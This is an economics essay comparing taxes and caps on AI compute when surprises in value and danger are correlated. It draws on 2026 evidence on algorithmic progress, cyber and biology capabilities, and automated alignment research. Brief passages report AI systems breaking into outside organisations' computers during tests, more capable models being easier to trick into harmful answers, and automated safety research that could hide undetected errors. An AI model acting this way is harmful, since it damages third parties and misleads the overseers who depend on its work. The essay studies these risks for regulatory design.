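The surprise in their model is a disaster, which gives the correlation the opposite sign. In the paper's example, the chance that a disaster will ever come starts at 20 per cent. There is about a 1 per cent chance that one arrives in the first year, which would raise that estimate to 100 per cent. If none arrives, the estimate falls to about 19 per cent. After a disaster, firms in the paper's main case stand to lose more than they produce, so they abandon the technology wherever they can. Demand therefore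 collapses when the danger rises sharply, as in the accident row of the table.

The policy that follows is a tax on each sector's use of the new technology. The best tax equals the expected damage that firms ignore:

τ = μλη(δ − γ)Q / (ρ − g).

Here μ is the current estimate of the chance that a disaster will ever come, λ is how fast it tends to arrive if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The part of δ that firms bear themselves is γ, the discount rate is ρ, and the technology's growth rate is g. In a sector where damage would be four times output and firms would bear half of it, the paper's starting values give a tax of about 71 per cent of output if the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and five times output if it improves by 3.8 per cent. If a regulator expected the slower rate and the faster one occurred, it would set the tax at one seventh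 of the right level.

This tax changes continuously as the technology improves and the estimated chance of disaster falls, so the paper does not compare a fixed tax with a fixed cap. It does show that a uniform tax cannot change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Firms that bear little of the damage adopt first, even if their sectors are the most harmful to everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a "regulatory sandbox", which bars the most harmful sectors from using the technology until a set date. They find that some version of the sandbox always improves on having no rule, and that combining it with a tax is better than either alone.

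### Other work on AI

Other economic models contain parts of the same link. In Gan's second model, hazard rises with capability, and safety knowledge reduces all later hazard. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two competing firms and measures how far the leader's capability exceeds a safety threshold. An unexpected jump in capability would widen that gap, and an unexpected safety advance that raised the threshold would narrow it.

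Some papers favour other rules for reasons unrelated to correlation. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that taxes fall short because developers hold different beliefs about risk and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs. They propose that the regulator first decide whether a system needs a sandbox trial, then use the results to decide whether to release it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) supports limits on the pace of development that adapt as society learns, because such limits work well regardless of the firm's preferences or how it learns.

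A search of economics papers, blogs and forums found no work that applies Stavins's correlation result to AI. The closest is the post by felipecalerof, who does not mention Weitzman but reasons much as Weitzman did about slopes, favouring caps where harm jumps sharply and taxes where it grows smoothly. felipecalerof also argues that taxes let the most valuable uses of AI continue, but a footnote makes an exception where those willing to pay the most also create the most risk, such as AI companies using AI to speed up their own research.

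That exception concerns differences between users, not surprises over time. It also applies to tradable permits, since these too go to whoever will pay the most. It would become a joint surprise if the most dangerous uses unexpectedly became the most profitable. Compute would then move towards those uses, and the average unit would do more harm. A cap would not prevent this shift, but it would keep total compute from growing as well.

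## Better algorithms and cheaper chips under a compute limit

A rule on frontier AI would most likely count physical compute, the number of operations that chips carry out. Developers can get more AI for their money if chips become cheaper or if algorithms improve so that each operation achieves more. The rule counts an operation the same in both cases, but only better algorithms make each operation more dangerous. They can also raise or lower the value of an operation, depending on how strongly demand for AI responds to its price.

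### Cheaper chips

Cheaper chips lower production costs, so developers gain more from every unit of compute. Each unit still runs the same number of operations on the same algorithms and causes as much harm as the regulator expected. The shift ratio k is therefore zero, and the tax does better in this model, unless the lower price also attracts less careful buyers.

Falling chip prices can offset a small tax. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded to a proposal to tax each request sent to a language model. He argued that compute prices are falling so quickly that the tax would cause little delay unless it made up most of the cost of use. If a unit costs 60 before tax, a 10 per cent fall in that cost offsets a tax of 6, while a tax of 40 is offset only after a fall of two thirds.

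### Better algorithms and effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute (q) multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (A), as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. If a new training method needs half as many operations to reach the same capability, A doubles, and the same chips supply twice as much effective compute.

Customers care about effective compute, and we can describe their demand by its elasticity, e. When the price of effective compute falls by 1 per cent, they buy about e per cent more. Let p be the full price of a unit of physical compute, including any tax. That unit contains A units of effective compute, so each of those costs p/A. With constant elasticity, demand for effective compute is

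D × (p/A)<sup>−e</sup> = D × p<sup>−e</sup> × A<sup>e</sup>,

where D measures how large demand is at any given price. A tax leaves p unchanged if chip makers can supply more at the same cost. Effective compute then grows as A<sup>e</sup>, and physical compute, which is effective compute divided by A, grows as A<sup>e−1</sup>. Under a binding cap, physical compute cannot change, so effective compute grows in proportion to A.

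The table shows what happens when A doubles.

| Effect of doubling A | e = 2 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the last unit of physical compute under the cap | × 1.41 | × 0.5 |
| Physical compute under the tax | × 2 | × 0.71 |
| Effective compute under the tax | × 4 | × 1.41 |
| Effective compute under the cap | × 2 | × 2 |

After the doubling, a unit of physical compute does twice as much work, but the extra supply lowers the price of that work. With e = 2, the price falls by less than half, so the unit is worth more and developers under the tax buy more chips. With e = 0.5, the price falls to a quarter, so the unit is worth half as much and developers buy fewer chips. In general, the unit's value changes by a factor of A<sup>1−1/e</sup>, which is above 1 only if e is above 1.

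The cap row applies only if permits still have a price. A unit that was worth 100 and cost 60 would no longer be worth running if its value halved to 50. With e = 0.5, developers would then stop at about 55 units instead of 60, and effective compute would rise 1.83-fold.

If harm grows in proportion to effective compute, the doubling makes each physical unit twice as dangerous, whatever e is. If e is above 1, the unit's value also rises, so k is positive and the tax amplifies the effect of the doubling. If e is below 1, the unit's value falls, so k is negative and the tax dampens the effect. If e is exactly 1, physical compute stays the same under either a tax or a cap.

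Even with an elasticity above 1, a cap is better only if k exceeds the break-even value of 0.375. If a unit earns 100 and does 40 of harm, an unexpected 10 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the harm by 4. With e = 2, it raises the unit's value by about 5, so k is 0.8 and the cap is better. If the unit did only 10 of harm, the harm would rise by 1, k would be 0.2 and the tax would be better. As e gets close to 1, k becomes very large, but the unit's value hardly changes, so the difference between the tax and the cap shrinks to zero.

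Harm may not be proportional to effective compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 tests, and found that each doubling of training compute adds roughly the same amount of capability. If harm were proportional to this score, better algorithms would raise total harm without making an additional physical unit of compute more harmful, and k would be zero.

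But the length of task that a model can complete grows exponentially with the score. If harm followed task length, the central estimates from Ho and colleagues imply that doubling A would make an additional unit about 54 per cent more harmful. The correlation is therefore positive only if harm rises faster than test scores and the elasticity is above 1.

### What prices and spending reveal about demand

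An elasticity above 1 would make total spending rise as prices fall, and this is what has happened. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of using a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years. American firms told the Atlanta Fed (2026) that they spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026.

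Training shows the same pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that physical compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency twofold to sixfold. If nothing else had changed, physical compute would have grown as A<sup>e−1</sup>, so a fivefold rise in compute alongside a threefold rise in efficiency would imply that e was about 2.5. The full efficiency range gives values from 1.9 to 3.3.

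Chips also became cheaper, firms found new uses for AI, and models became able to do things that nobody could buy before. These changes would have raised compute purchases even without better algorithms. If efficiency tripled and e were only 0.5, D would have had to grow almost ninefold in a year to produce the same fivefold rise in compute. That is a large increase but a possible one in such a young industry, so the trends suggest a high elasticity but don't prove it.

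Demirer and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of price using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where several companies run the same freely available models at different prices. Comparing companies that offered the same model on the same day, they found that a 1 per cent lower price went with sales of about 1.11 per cent more tokens (the fragments of text that companies charge for). The standard error was 0.22, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.5 per cent.

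Much of that response came from customers switching between sellers, so total demand must respond less. OpenRouter's software also chooses sellers partly by price, which may exaggerate how much customers themselves care about price. Demirer and colleagues take their results as evidence against a short-run "Jevons paradox", in which greater efficiency increases total use of a resource. They leave open the possibility of a larger response over several years, since firms take time to decide how to use AI.

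Data from a more recent price cut have the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI had lowered the prices of two models after making the systems that run them more efficient. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, the discounted models. Most of the market share they gained came from other laboratories, so these figures greatly overstate how much the whole market responded to the lower prices.

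Token prices are also a poor guide to the price of effective compute, because a more expensive token from a better model may still cost less for the work it does. OpenRouter found that customers who moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026 paid 49 to 92 per cent more per token, and the programmer Simon Willison notes that Google plans to double the prices of two Gemini 4 models in December. In 2025, the average price OpenRouter customers paid per token stayed roughly the same while they moved to more capable models.

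A chip shortage works like a cap. When every chip is in use, better algorithms cannot bring more physical compute into service until manufacturers build it, so a tax would not amplify the surprise until supply caught up. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, in *There's not enough AI*, quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying that cloud companies had sold out of AI chips. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* credits one of the company's models with work that cut the model's own running cost by 20 per cent, but still says that meeting demand will take more compute.

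The elasticity is therefore probably above 1 over several years but may be below 1 over several months. If so, algorithmic surprises favour a cap more when the regulator must fix the rule for a long time. The elasticity could also fall as more demand comes from users who cannot do without AI. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues, without giving estimates, that small developers respond strongly to price while hospitals and makers of self-driving cars hardly respond at all. As the elasticity fell, better algorithms would increasingly reduce demand for chips instead of raising it.

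### A fixed cap does not fix danger

A cap on physical compute holds effective compute constant only if algorithms do not improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a cap fixed at 60 units would allow six times as much effective compute after one year and 36 times as much after two.

They reached this figure by comparing models within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained in the same way, to see how much extra compute raises capability. They attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better algorithms and data. The results differed widely between families, so the estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold a year. On the central estimate, algorithms alone add about 0.3 points a year to the capability score, out of a total of 0.55 for the leading models. Freezing training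 compute would therefore remove only about half of each year's gain.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates even faster progress. It puts the yearly fall in the minimum compute needed to match an existing capability at about 60-fold on average across capability levels, with a median of 16-fold. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because developers can use a leading model's output to train smaller ones.

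Results for individual capability levels ranged from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this range as a sign that the method is unreliable, and blamed two inefficient models for the high average. When the post's author removed those models, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The author's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance of falling between twofold and 200-fold.

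Older estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of a roughly threefold to fourfold gain per year. One of them separates better algorithms from cheaper chips by dividing out the fall in hardware prices.

The next table shows how fast a cap of 60 units would have to shrink to hold effective compute constant at each rate.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Time for the cap to halve | Cap after one year | Cap after two years |
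|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older estimates, lower end | 3× | 7.6 months | 20 | 6.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, leading models | 6× | 4.6 months | 10 | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9× | 3.8 months | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 3 months | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 2 months | 1 | 0.02 |

The lower rows are most relevant to how soon smaller developers can reach today's frontier, and the rows from Ho and colleagues are most relevant to what the largest developers can do under the cap. A tax erodes in the same way. If it doubles the full price of physical compute, a sixfold annual gain brings the price of effective compute back to its old level in less than five months.

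A regulator could shrink the cap to offset the expected improvement, but the remaining uncertainty is large. Epoch AI's best guess is a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to 50-fold. If the cap shrank tenfold over a year, effective compute would end up at one fifth of the planned level with a twofold improvement and five times that level with a 50-fold improvement.

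The cap might slow algorithmic progress itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it measures, on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help more when developers use more compute. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, switching from an older design to the transformer, the design behind most current language models, made training 6.3 times as efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If a cap kept training runs from growing, developers would miss the gains that come with scale. A tax would let runs grow if e were above 1, and the resulting gains would add to the original surprise.

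Those experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> operations, and the paper's conclusions about frontier models extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond that. Epoch AI also thinks that better training data explains much of the progress, and notes that capabilities recently improved without much growth in training compute. A regulator should not count on a compute cap to slow algorithmic progress.

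### When a surprise changes the slopes

Cheaper chips raise the net value of every unit of compute by the same amount without changing the slope, so they fit the linear model exactly. Better algorithms change the slope too. Before subtracting production costs of 60, the value of a unit of compute in the model is 160 − q. If customers pay for effective compute, Aq, this becomes A × (160 − Aq). Doubling A from 1 gives 320 − 4q, which starts twice as high and falls four times as steeply.

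An improvement of 10 per cent raises the value of the sixtieth unit from 100 to about 103, but a doubling lowers it to 80. Danger rises in both cases because each effective unit does at least as much harm as before. Value and danger are therefore positively correlated for small improvements but negatively correlated for the doubling, even though demand for effective compute never changed. The sign changes because elasticity falls as we move down a straight demand line, and it drops below 1 before the doubling is complete. The earlier assumption of constant elasticity rules out such a change, so a k measured from small surprises may have the wrong sign for a breakthrough.

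Hoel and Karp (2001), in *Taxes and quotas for a stock pollutant with multiplicative uncertainty*, worked out what uncertain slopes do to the choice between taxes and caps, without any correlation with damage. In their model, a surprise θ, which averages 1, divides the slope of the private benefit curve. At a given tax, activity is θ times its expected level. In the one-period version, with the tax and the cap each at its best level, the tax wins only if

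b/f < (E[1/θ] − 1) / Var(θ),

where E[1/θ] is the average of 1/θ. Weitzman's rule has a 1 on the right-hand side, however large the surprises are and whatever pattern they follow. Here both matter.

If θ is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal odds, its variance is 0.25 and the right-hand side is 1.33, so the tax can do better even when the damage curve is somewhat steeper than the benefit curve. If θ is instead 0.75 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2, the mean and variance are the same, but the right-hand side falls to 0.67. When the two curves are equally steep, the tax does better in the first case and the cap does better in the second. Rare, large increases in demand for compute therefore strengthen the case for a cap more than frequent, moderate ones do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* traces most of the gains it found to two innovations, so algorithmic progress may well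 follow this uneven pattern.

Hoel and Karp then studied carbon dioxide using a version in which pollution accumulates. Taxes still did better for plausible damage estimates, but uncertain slopes made the result much less secure. In their earlier model, where surprises only raised or lowered the cost curve, even a slope ratio 1,000 times their best estimate would not have favoured a cap. With uncertain slopes, a ratio 30 times their best estimate was enough to favour a cap if the stock of carbon in the air was already large.

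## What the evidence says about joint surprises

The evidence leans towards a positive correlation, mainly because one leading developer's sales and the hacking skills of new models both exceeded expectations in early 2026. Evidence from biology and safety research is mixed, and some of it suggests a negative correlation. Nothing published so far shows whether the shift ratio k is above or below the break-even value of 0.375.

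### What it would take to measure k

To test for joint surprises, a regulator would check whether forecasts of commercial value and harm missed in the same direction at the same time. It would need to forecast how much the last permitted unit of compute will be worth to developers and how much harm it will do, and then compare those forecasts with what happened. If it plotted the harm surprises against the value surprises, k would be the slope of the line of best fit.

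A cap would supply half of these data automatically, because the permit price shows what one more unit is worth to developers. Nothing similar exists for damage. The closest substitute is a survey such as *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about epidemics caused by people. The median expert put the yearly chance of one that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, expected deaths rise from 300 a year to 1,500. To estimate v, the surprise in marginal damage, a regulator would still have to put a money value on those deaths and work out how much of the increase came from one more unit of compute.

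No one seems to have estimated k for AI, and a precise estimate would take a long time even with perfect data. Suppose surprises about value and damage have equal spreads and a true correlation of 0.5, so that k is 0.5. Distinguishing this from zero with the usual 95 per cent confidence would take at least 16 independent periods, or four years of quarterly data. Distinguishing it from 0.375 would take almost 190 periods, or about 47 years.

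### Early 2026

At Anthropic's developer conference in May 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had planned for anything from slight to tenfold growth, according to CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*. In the first quarter, revenue and usage instead grew at a rate that would amount to 80-fold growth over a year.

The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, overstates the growth. Eighty-fold was the annual rate, which means that revenue tripled in the quarter. Anthropic's most optimistic plan assumed tenfold growth a year, which would have multiplied revenue by about 1.8 over the same period. Anthropic therefore ended the quarter with roughly 70 per cent more revenue than that plan implied, which is still a large error for a three-month forecast.

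Other details suggest that an additional unit of compute also became more valuable, which rising revenue alone does not show. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic could not get enough compute and that users complained about increasingly strict limits. The company then rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre with 220,000 Nvidia chips built by Elon Musk's xAI, although Musk had called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil". A developer that rents from a hostile rival to serve customers whose use it has been limiting probably values one more unit highly. The surprise was smaller for the industry as a whole, since some of Anthropic's customers preferred its programming tool to those of competitors and might otherwise have paid those competitors.

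Models' hacking skills also improved faster than expected. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cyber tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had "substantially exceeded" both trends.

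AISI could not measure by how much, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. A newer version of the model also became the first to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, although those networks had no active defences. AISI does not know whether these results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It warns that its fitted curve is not a prediction, but the curve is still a reasonable guide to what a regulator relying on AISI's data would have expected.

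General ability showed no comparable surprise. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score, and Epoch AI had estimated that the best models' scores had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. The leading model of December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 155.1. At that pace, the top score would have reached 160.5 by 23 April 2026, the day GPT-5.5 Pro came out with a score of 161.7, which put it about one month ahead of the trend.

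Epoch AI's later trend line gives 160.1 for the same day, with a 90 per cent range from 157.2 to 164.8. This is a weaker test because the fit already includes the early-2026 models. The index also has no score for Mythos Preview, so the largest surprise may be missing from it.

Anthropic's sales grew even though its models were not the best on this index. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was the company's highest scorer that quarter at 155.0, below the trend of 157.1 for leading models. Customers were paying for something more specific than general ability. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes much of the growth to companies using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Because programming skill also helps with hacking, an unexpected gain in it would raise both value and danger but barely change an average of many tests.

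The evidence from early 2026 is therefore consistent with a positive k if we compare danger with commercial value rather than general ability. A regulator who watched only the general index would have seen almost no surprise and concluded that there was nothing to correlate.

GPT-5.5 came out three weeks after the first quarter ended, so it cannot explain that quarter's sales. AISI's estimate changed between November and February, which overlaps better with the quarter. If a rule lasted a year, all of these surprises would fall in the same period, but they might not if it changed every quarter.

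Models' better hacking skills may also have done less harm than one would expect from their scores. Defenders told AISI that they had become much better at finding vulnerabilities with the help of recent models.

### Dangerous skills and general ability

An older body of evidence compares models with one another rather than outcomes with forecasts. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a general ability score based on 12 tests. They then measured how closely this score correlated with the models' results on safety tests, including one of knowledge useful for weapons. That test counts a wrong answer as safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to have more dangerous knowledge. The correlations were −0.88 for biology, −0.81 for chemistry and −0.86 for computer security.

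These figures are weaker evidence about k than their size suggests. They show that more capable models also have more dangerous knowledge, a pattern a regulator can see in advance and write into the rule. They do suggest that a model that turned out more capable than expected would probably have more dangerous knowledge than expected too. But multiple-choice questions about weapons measure knowledge, which is only one of the things an attacker needs.

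Other results from Ren and colleagues support a negative link. Scores on about half of the safety tests they examined improved with general ability. For example, models with higher general ability scores were more likely to give answers that people preferred, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.79 on two common tests. They also note that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more harm if misused. An unexpected gain in ability could therefore reduce damage from accidents and increase damage from misuse, and the sign of k would depend on which makes up more of the total.

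Safeguards could break the link between capability and misuse if they improved as fast as capability, but there is little sign that this happens automatically. In the 2024 data, more capable models were slightly easier to trick into harmful answers, with correlations between capability and resistance of −0.28 to −0.43 for three attack methods. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores. In biology, it found no clear relationship between a model's knowledge of hazards and how often it refused harmful requests. If refusals are independent of knowledge, an unexpected increase in knowledge raises potential harm without a matching improvement in protection.

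The more recent *CyberDualEval* (2026) questions whether skill scores can stand in for danger. It argues that most cyber tests measure a model's competence without separating harmless uses from malicious ones, so a rising score could mean better attacks, better defences or both. This also weakens the early-2026 evidence, because AISI's measure of task length reflects competence.

### How soon open models follow

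Developers can restrict who uses a dangerous model, but this protection weakens once anyone can download a similar one. Scores from Epoch AI give a rough estimate of how long that takes. The table compares each of five open models with the first closed model that scored at least as high.

| Open model | Release | Score | First closed model to match it | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 6.7 |
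| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 4.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 |

The delays are approximate. The index rises by about 14 points a year, so an error of 2 points in a score changes the estimated delay by almost two months. Models with the same score may also differ in their skill at hacking or biology.

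If a regulator fixes a tax or cap for a year, an unexpected ability in a closed model could reach open models before the rule changes. The original developer's safeguards would then do less to limit the damage, which makes a positive k more likely for surprises that begin at the frontier.

A surprise in the delay itself would instead make k negative, because free copies take sales from developers and spread the dangerous skill. The five delays are too few and vary too much to show whether this has happened.

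### Biology forecasts missed in both directions

The median respondent in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 could do so within months of the survey. By the experts' own reasoning, the yearly risk of a major epidemic was then five times their baseline estimate, so on this measure they had badly underestimated the danger.

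A test of practical skill gave a different result. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model how a laboratory produces a virus. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks.

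| Success rate for the three central tasks | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Four people succeeded with AI and five without it, so the trial found no significant effect. The forecasters had expected AI to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, which was too high. A rough calculation from the observed counts puts the largest plausible gain at about 6 points.

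The trial is much less conclusive about relative improvement. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' 2.3. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

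AISI got a more worrying result with a different test. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. A chatbot helps more with writing a plan than with carrying it out by hand, which may explain much of the difference between the two results. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

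The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the trial's results. They also thought an outbreak would be twice as likely if a later trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, so in their view damage rises much more slowly than skill.

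In biology, test scores and laboratory work therefore gave opposite surprises about danger in the same year. Neither comes with a forecast of commercial value for the same months, so neither can establish the sign of k by itself. If AI sales were beating expectations that summer, the test scores would imply a positive k and the trial a negative one. The trial's models are now more than a year old, and no one appears to have published a similar trial with models from 2026.

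### AI that makes AI safer

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that an unexpectedly able model might also make safeguards cheaper. The researchers had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models, including deception, flattery and obedience to disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. The agents would propose a method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, and use the score to choose what to try next.

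The best methods reduced all ten behaviours, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents cost roughly $130 for that time, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips used for training. One researcher cost up to $1,200 for eight hours.

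The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from their results, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues also point out that the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes the models used as agents.

In a second experiment, which was closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours developing safety training for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The training used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full safety training.

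Researchers already knew how to measure all of these problems. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. A failure that appears only after days of work takes much longer to study than one that appears in a half-hour experiment. If a capability surprise makes models dangerous before it makes them safer, k could be positive under a one-year rule and lower under a five-year rule.

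*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how this evidence could mislead. Much alignment research involves judgments that are hard for people to check, so automated research could look convincing while containing errors that neither humans nor other agents notice. Developers would then be more confident and release more, and estimated danger would fall while actual danger rose. The regulator's data would show a negative correlation when the true one was positive.

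### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI systems had broken into outside organisations' computers during tests, and both then cut back some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run, which restarted on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training and a halt to outside cyber tests. After another incident on 20 September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause training of its most capable models, and Reuters reported that the company had also shelved a release planned for October.

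In the linear model, developers ignore harm to others, but these companies reacted to news of danger even though no tax or cap required it. They may have feared lawsuits, new laws or damage to their own systems and reputations. Whatever the reason, continuing became less attractive to them when estimated danger rose, which is the negative correlation expected after an accident. Under a tax, the paused compute would go unused unless other developers had new reasons to expand. Under a binding cap, a paused company could sell its permits to a rival, leaving total activity unchanged.

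The effect on k is probably small because most of the pauses were short. Suppose incidents raise marginal damage by 20 for a year, and a pause lowers the value of a unit by 20 for four weeks. Averaged over the year, the value falls by about 1.5. The product of the two surprises is then about −31, compared with −400 if the lower value had lasted all year.

Customers do not seem to have left either. Axios reported on 29 September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. A mid-August report gave a figure of more than $40 billion, though the two may not be comparable. If demand kept growing while the incidents raised estimates of danger, the year as a whole would look more like a joint surprise than the pauses do.

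### Errors that could hide or create a correlation

A regulator that used revenue to measure surprises about value would tend to underestimate k. Some unexpected revenue comes from customers switching between developers. Suppose the true k is 0.5, but half of the variance in measured value surprises comes from switching unrelated to danger. The estimate would be 0.25, and the regulator would choose the tax when the cap was better. Revenue also leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay, so an unexpected benefit to society may not appear in it.

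Errors that affect both measures can have the opposite effect. An impressive announcement may persuade customers to buy and assessors to raise their estimates of danger, even if the model is no more capable than expected. If value and danger were truly unrelated but both measures contained the same exaggeration, with a variance equal to that of the true surprises in value, the estimated k would be 0.5. The regulator would then choose the cap when the tax was better. Amodei's growth figures came from his own company, at an event for the developers who buy its products. AISI ran its own tests, so the early-2026 cyber evidence is less exposed to this error than the revenue evidence.

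## How little correlation is enough when damages are poorly known

A regulator without a measured k can still work out how strong the correlation must be to favour a cap. The value of k is the correlation times the ratio of the spread of damage surprises to the spread of value surprises, and the base model favours a cap when k exceeds 0.375. If the two spreads are equal, the correlation must therefore exceed 0.375. If damage surprises are three times as large as value surprises, it must exceed 0.125, and if they are ten times as large, it must exceed 0.0375.

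Damage is probably the less certain of the two, since no market price reveals it.

| Spread of damage surprises ÷ spread of value surprises | Correlation above which a cap is better | Advantage of the tax at a correlation of +0.3 | Advantage of the tax at a correlation of −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | +30 | +270 |
| 3 | 0.125 | −210 | +510 |
| 10 | 0.0375 | −1,050 | +1,350 |

In the last row, k is 3 or −3. When k is 3, good news of 20 raises marginal damage by 60 on average. The 20 units that developers add under the tax are worth 1,000 to them but cause 2,050 of harm. When k is −3, the same 20 units make outsiders better off by 350, so the tax gains 1,350.

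At this ratio, the slopes matter much less than the correlation. A flat damage curve would add 50 to the tax's advantage, and one as steep as the private benefit curve would subtract 150, while the correlation moves the result by 1,200 in either direction. Stranlund (2015) makes the general point in *A Note on Correlated Uncertainty and Hybrid Environmental Policies* that constant marginal damage is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tax to be the best policy when the surprises are correlated.

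### When the sign is in doubt

Suppose the regulator believes that k is either 3 or −3 but does not know which. The formula is linear in the covariance, so a regulator who cares only about the average outcome can average the two cases. If the probability that k = 3 is p, the average advantage of the tax is 1,350 − 2,400p, so the cap is better once p passes about 56 per cent. The threshold would be 58 per cent with a flat damage curve and 50 per cent with equally steep curves.

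The sizes of the two possible values matter as well as their probabilities. If k is either 1 or −3, the average passes 0.375 only when the positive case is at least 84 per cent likely. (Where the spread of value surprises also differs between the cases, the regulator has to average the covariances and not the ratios.)

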